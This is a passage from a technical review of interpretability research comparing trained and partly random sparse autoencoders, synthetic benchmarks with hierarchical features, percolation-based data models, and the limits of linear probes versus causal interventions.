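- A soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

For BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

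| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also came close on automated interpretability, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. In this test, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent fires.

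The paper's main comparison uses the best restricted SAE for each score, and no single one matched the trained SAE on every score. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Training therefore helps, but the gains look small given the claim that one SAE has found the model's features and the other has random ones.

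The restricted SAEs may not be fully random. A soft-frozen latent can tilt a long way towards a real feature, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start is almost certain not to have a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment. The latent's encoder is also free to learn when the feature is present, and sparse probing uses only the encoder. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the cleaner control for sparse probing, and it did worst on that test.

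They conclude that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, which they present as a criticism of the scores and not of SAEs in general. Chanin's audit supports that conclusion in a different way, at least for telling good SAEs from very good ones.

### TopK against Matryoshka

Korznikov and colleagues also built a synthetic test, and its ranking conflicts with that of SynthSAEBench. It has 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and no hierarchy. The features fire independently, about 20 at a time. In one version every feature fires equally often, and in the other the rates range from about 6% to 0.0003%. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the number that fire at a time.

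They compared BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and TopK. TopK is a stricter version of BatchTopK that keeps exactly the 20 strongest latents in every example. When all features fired at equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When firing rates were unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

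On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came out best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK, so the two results don't contradict each other about TopK directly. They do conflict about Matryoshka, which beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU on SynthSAEBench and had no such lead here. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns against comparing the recovery percentages, because the two tests differ in their generators, SAE designs and matching criteria. The main differences are these:

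| | Test without hierarchy | SynthSAEBench | What researchers have varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | None | 128 trees | Deeper trees, but never a version with no trees |
| Overlap | 3,200 features in 100 dimensions | 16,384 features in 768 dimensions | From 256 to 1,536 dimensions in SynthSAEBench, without TopK |
| Dictionary size | One latent per feature | One latent per four features | Nothing systematic |
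| Firing rates | Equal, or spread over four orders of magnitude | Power law from 40% to 0.05% before the tree rules | Equal against unequal in one test; all rates scaled together in the other |

The lack of hierarchy is an obvious possible cause, since the nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE is meant for parent and child features, and independent features have no such structure. Overlap between feature directions is a strong candidate too. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the noise from overlap is roughly $\sqrt{20/100}$, or nearly half, of a typical feature's strength. Around 50 absent features will then look at least as strong as a typical one of the 20 present, so even an encoder given the true directions couldn't pick the right 20 by projection. In SynthSAEBench the noise is only about a fifth of a feature's strength, and absent features almost never look that strong. A design could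 still learn the right directions from many noisy examples, as TopK did, but its latents would often fire at the wrong times, which Korznikov and colleagues did not measure because they scored only directions.

Making firing rates unequal cut TopK's recovery by more than half, but TopK led under both settings, so firing rates alone don't explain the conflict.

Korznikov and colleagues provide the most informative comparison in an appendix, where they ran their four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench itself. They scored recovery by the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents:

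| SAE | L0 = 20 | L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka ranks last on the same data where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it ranked first. Because the generator is the same, hierarchy, overlap and firing rates can't fully explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the SAEs and the scoring.

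The two studies probably used different dictionary sizes. If the average runs over all 16,384 features, as the recovery score in Korznikov and colleagues' own test does, an SAE with 4,096 latents could hardly exceed 0.4, because three quarters of the features would have no latent. TopK's 0.83 would then require a much wider SAE than the ones Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained. Korznikov and colleagues also reused the training settings from their own test, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their Matryoshka SAE with an auxiliary loss and group sizes that suited the benchmark.

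TopK's lead may also overstate how well it separates the features. At an L0 of 20, it explained 90% of the variance. But SynthSAEBench has about 34 active features of similar strength per example, so 20 latents that each matched one feature could explain at most about three quarters of it. TopK must have been combining features or exploiting accidental overlaps. An average similarity of 0.64 is also compatible with a good deal of absorption, which F1 would help detect, but the appendix doesn't report F1.

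Tests on real models don't settle the matter either. On Gemma, partly random versions of TopK scored close to the trained one, as they had for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of their simplified synthetic setup. But if the proxy scores barely differ between trained and partly random SAEs, they can't show that TopK recovers features no better than BatchTopK does. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, tests on board-game models, where the board state provides a known answer, also did not separate Matryoshka from other designs.

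One could resolve much of this with fairly little compute by training TopK and Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench with identical settings, at both 4,096 and 16,384 latents, with and without the trees, and reporting both F1 and the similarity of the directions.

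## Networks trained on data with a known hierarchy

SynthSAEBench computes its activations from a formula, so they contain the hierarchy by construction. A real network learns its activations from data. To study that process, researchers train a network on data with a known hierarchy, then look for the hierarchy in its activations. The ground truth describes only the data, so the network may have learned those variables, learned different ones, or done the task without any.

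### Data from percolation clusters

*Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson, 2026) bases its data on percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies randomly formed clusters. Each site on a grid is occupied with the same probability, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. Above a critical probability, an infinite cluster appears. The data model sets the probability to exactly this critical value and uses a grid with so many dimensions that clusters almost never contain loops. Each occupied site is a data point, and each cluster is a tree of linked points.

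The hierarchy comes from assembling a cluster one link at a time, in random order. Each link joins two pieces. For every link, the model creates a hidden variable that all the points in both pieces share, and places it above the variables already at the top of each piece. Each point also has a variable of its own at the bottom. Every variable gets a random value $z$ from a standard Gaussian. The network must predict a target for each point, which is the sum of the values on the path down to it, rescaled by the path's length:

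$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d}}\sum_{i=0}^{d} z_i,$$

where $d$ is the point's depth in the hierarchy. As with jet length in Spaceshapes, a hidden variable exists only for the points below it.

The grid is too large to simulate directly, since even 10 sites per side in 100 dimensions makes $10^{100}$ sites, so Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson use a known equivalence between critical clusters and random trees. Their algorithm, the cyclic coalescent, arranges the points in random order around a circle. It then repeatedly draws a random point and links it to a random point in the next piece around the circle, merging the two pieces. Large pieces therefore merge more often, as the theory requires.

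Take four points in the circle B, D, A, C:

1. The program draws D. The next piece is A, so it links D to A and creates the variable $v_1$ above both.
2. It draws A. The piece {D, A} merges with C, and $v_2$ goes above $v_1$ and C.
3. It draws B. The next piece is {D, A, C}, and $v_3$ goes above B and $v_2$.

Suppose $v_3=1.0$, $v_2=-0.5$ and $v_1=0.8$, and the points' own values are −0.4 for A, 0.2 for B, −1.0 for C and 0.3 for D.

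| Point | Variables on its path | Sum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $v_3, v_2, v_1$, own | 0.9 | $0.9/\sqrt4 = 0.45$ |
| B | $v_3$, own | 1.2 | $1.2/\sqrt2 = 0.85$ |
| C | $v_3, v_2$, own | −0.5 | $-0.5/\sqrt3 = -0.29$ |
| D | $v_3, v_2, v_1$, own | 1.6 | $1.6/\sqrt4 = 0.80$ |

The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points. Sampling a cluster with its hierarchy takes only about 60% longer than linking the same number of points at random. To turn the tree into inputs, the program places one point in a 100-dimensional space and puts each linked neighbour one random step away.

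Theory fixes much of what had to be chosen for SynthSAEBench. Cluster sizes follow a power law with exponent 5/2. To produce this, the generator adds points one at a time. Each point starts a new cluster with probability $p$ and otherwise joins an existing one with probability proportional to its size. This gives an exponent of $(2-p)/(1-p)$, so $p$ must be 1/3. The clusters are also fractals of dimension 4: the number of points grows as the fourth power of the distance they span. This is because two points in a random tree of $s$ points are typically about $\sqrt s$ links apart, and a random walk of that many steps covers a distance of about $s^{1/4}$. The average point in such a cluster has about $\sqrt{\pi s/2}$ shared variables above it, or about 560 when $s$ is 200,000. The number of input dimensions and the formula for the target still have to be chosen.

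### What the probes found

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson trained a feed-forward network with three blocks on each of two data sets. The first was a single cluster of 200,000 points. The second began as 2 million points in many clusters, but they removed every cluster with fewer than 500 points. By the size law, that removes about 94% of the points, including all those in the small clusters that make the data sparse.

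The networks explained 94% of the variance in the target on the single cluster and 88% on the other set. A linear model of the raw input explained 51% and 39%.

They then trained linear probes to predict the hidden variables, using one probe for every fifth depth down to 200 and counting only variables shared by at least 150 points. The probes had consistently lower error on the network's activations than on the raw input. Both the error and the network's advantage over the raw input fell as a variable covered a larger share of its cluster. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson suggest that broad groups are already easy to tell apart by their position in the input space.

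A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the target of the closest training point and ignores the tree, explained 94% and 86% of the variance, so the task doesn't require a network to use the hidden variables. Position determines the value of every variable, so a probe could also succeed on a network that encoded only a point's position in detail. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson also probed for the running sums down each path and got similar results. The sums and the separate values describe the same hierarchy, and the probe results didn't favour either description. The same ambiguity arises with artificial grammars, where *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) notes that a language may have several equivalent sets of generating variables.

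No block of the network was clearly better than another, so there was no sign that the network builds up the hierarchy level by level. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, did see such a progression in a transformer. Their generator starts from one symbol and replaces each symbol with a pair, five times, to produce 32 tokens. In the trained network's first layer, the activation at the second token encoded the parent of the first two tokens. In the second layer, the activation at the fourth token encoded the grandparent of the first four. The match was less clean in the third and fourth layers. The results may differ from those on percolation data because a network has to work out the parents in this tree before it can work out a grandparent, whereas a percolation input gives a point's whole position at once.

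### A hierarchy and its flat twin

Experiments on hierarchical data alone can't show that the hierarchy caused a result, so Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained pairs of small transformers on data from two generators meant to differ only in hierarchy (*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*).

Both generators produce sequences of 128 tokens in 16 segments of 8. The hierarchical generator draws one of 4 values for a global variable once per sequence. For each segment, it draws one of 16 values for a local variable, and the global value makes some of these much more likely. A segment's first six tokens depend only on the local variable, and the seventh is a fixed cue. The eighth, the query token, depends on both variables, with 80% of the weight on the global one. A network can predict query tokens better if it infers the global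 value from earlier segments. The flat generator has no global variable. It draws query tokens from a table averaged over the four global values, so earlier segments don't help predict them.

Rohweder and colleagues looked for three things that researchers have found in language models:

- Induction heads are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it.
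- A function vector is a summary of earlier context. Adding it to the activations while the network reads only the last segment makes the right answer likelier.
- In the Hydra effect, later parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one.

Across ten pairs of networks, all three were much stronger after hierarchical training and close to zero after flat training. The average difference within pairs was between 1.8 and 4.5 times its standard deviation. The exception was a coarser Hydra measurement that disabled whole layers, where the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

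Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, vocabulary, training length and random seed, so none of these can explain the gap. The four-feature test of Chanin and colleagues is convincing for the same reason. It changes only whether one feature depends on another.

However, the two generators differ in more than the hierarchy. In the hierarchical data, a segment's own tokens reveal its local variable, which is a clue to the global value and so to the query token. Averaging over the global values also removes this clue, so the flat networks had less to learn within each segment. Redrawing the global variable for every segment would be a better control, because it would remove only what the segments share and keep the statistics of each segment the same.

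The function-vector result also follows almost directly from the design, because earlier segments in the flat data contain nothing useful about the last one. The induction result is better evidence, because Rohweder and colleagues measured it on random sequences unrelated to either generator. They conclude that hierarchy is necessary for all three phenomena, which is more than the experiment shows. A generator with a global variable and no local ones would test whether a network needs both levels or only some reason to use earlier text.

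Their larger comparison is less controlled. They trained networks of 17 million parameters either on text from a grammar with nested documents, paragraphs and sentences, or on text in which each token depends only on the few before it. Induction heads appeared after about 6,000 training steps on the grammar's text and never on the other text. But the grammar also gives each document its own set of frequent words, so the two kinds of text differ in several ways.

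### Readable, separate, used

A probe can find a generator variable in a network's activations even if training didn't put it there. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, where the best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state. A linear probe recovered these probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.93 when the symbols revealed the most about the hidden state, but it did about equally well on an untrained copy of the network. Even random weights pass on information about recent symbols, and a probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. The percolation study compared its probes only with the raw input, so it doesn't rule out that an untrained network would do as well. Its probes also worked better on the hidden units inside each block than on the activations passed between blocks,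 but there are four times as many hidden units, and extra random units alone can help a linear probe.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether each variable has its own part of the representation, using five independent processes whose outputs combine into a single token. Separate codes for the five processes would take up 10 dimensions, while a joint code would need 135 to reach 95% of its variance. The trained network's activations reached 95% with 11. Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time and found that the directions in which the activations moved became nearly perpendicular between processes during training. They report that the network also separated the processes when each depended on those above it in a chain. Each process takes up two dimensions, so the R4 score would undervalue this representation.

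The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses. Conversely, in the image networks studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), changing certain middle-layer activations flipped the network's count of objects, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

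A probe can be nearly perfect and still point in the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a transformer trained on a process with three hidden states, for which they could calculate the correct output given any belief about the state. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares and another by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then shifted the activations along each probe's directions and compared the network's output with the correct one.

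| Probe | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.002 |

The least-squares probe read the belief over 40 times more accurately, but shifting the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. Its formula explains why. Along each principal direction of the activations, a probe's weight is

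$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where cov is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. A direction with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.2. A direction with a variance of 0.00000001 and a covariance of only 0.000001 gets a weight of 100. With $\lambda/n$ at 0.01, the second weight drops to 0.0001 and the first hardly changes. More data would not have helped, since the probe had already seen every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions. Cagnetta and Acevedo avoid the problem by running the regression the other way and predicting the activations from the tree, so a variable that barely affects the activations gets little credit.

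An intervention on a variable should change everything that depends on it and nothing else, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that sets both requirements. Swapping in activations from other real inputs helps keep the test realistic. With the most revealing symbols, X found that replacing an activation with one from a sequence in a different state changed the output distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.236, compared with 0.009 for a sequence in the same state. With the least revealing symbols, the figures were 0.003 and 0.001. Disabling a component is a less reliable test because of the Hydra effect, in which the rest of the network compensates for the lost part. If networks trained on hierarchical data do this, as Rohweder and colleagues found, a component can matter even though removing it changes little.

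The percolation data would suit such a test because the formula gives the correct answer. In the four-point example, raising $v_2$ from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the output by 0.5 for A and D and by 0.58 for C, and not change it for B. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson ran no interventions and call their probes a proof of concept. The effect would be small on their 200,000-point cluster. The average point there has about 560 shared variables above it, so changing one of them by 1 should move the output by about 0.04, while the network's typical error is about 0.16. An experimenter would have to average over many points or change a run of consecutive variables on the path at once.
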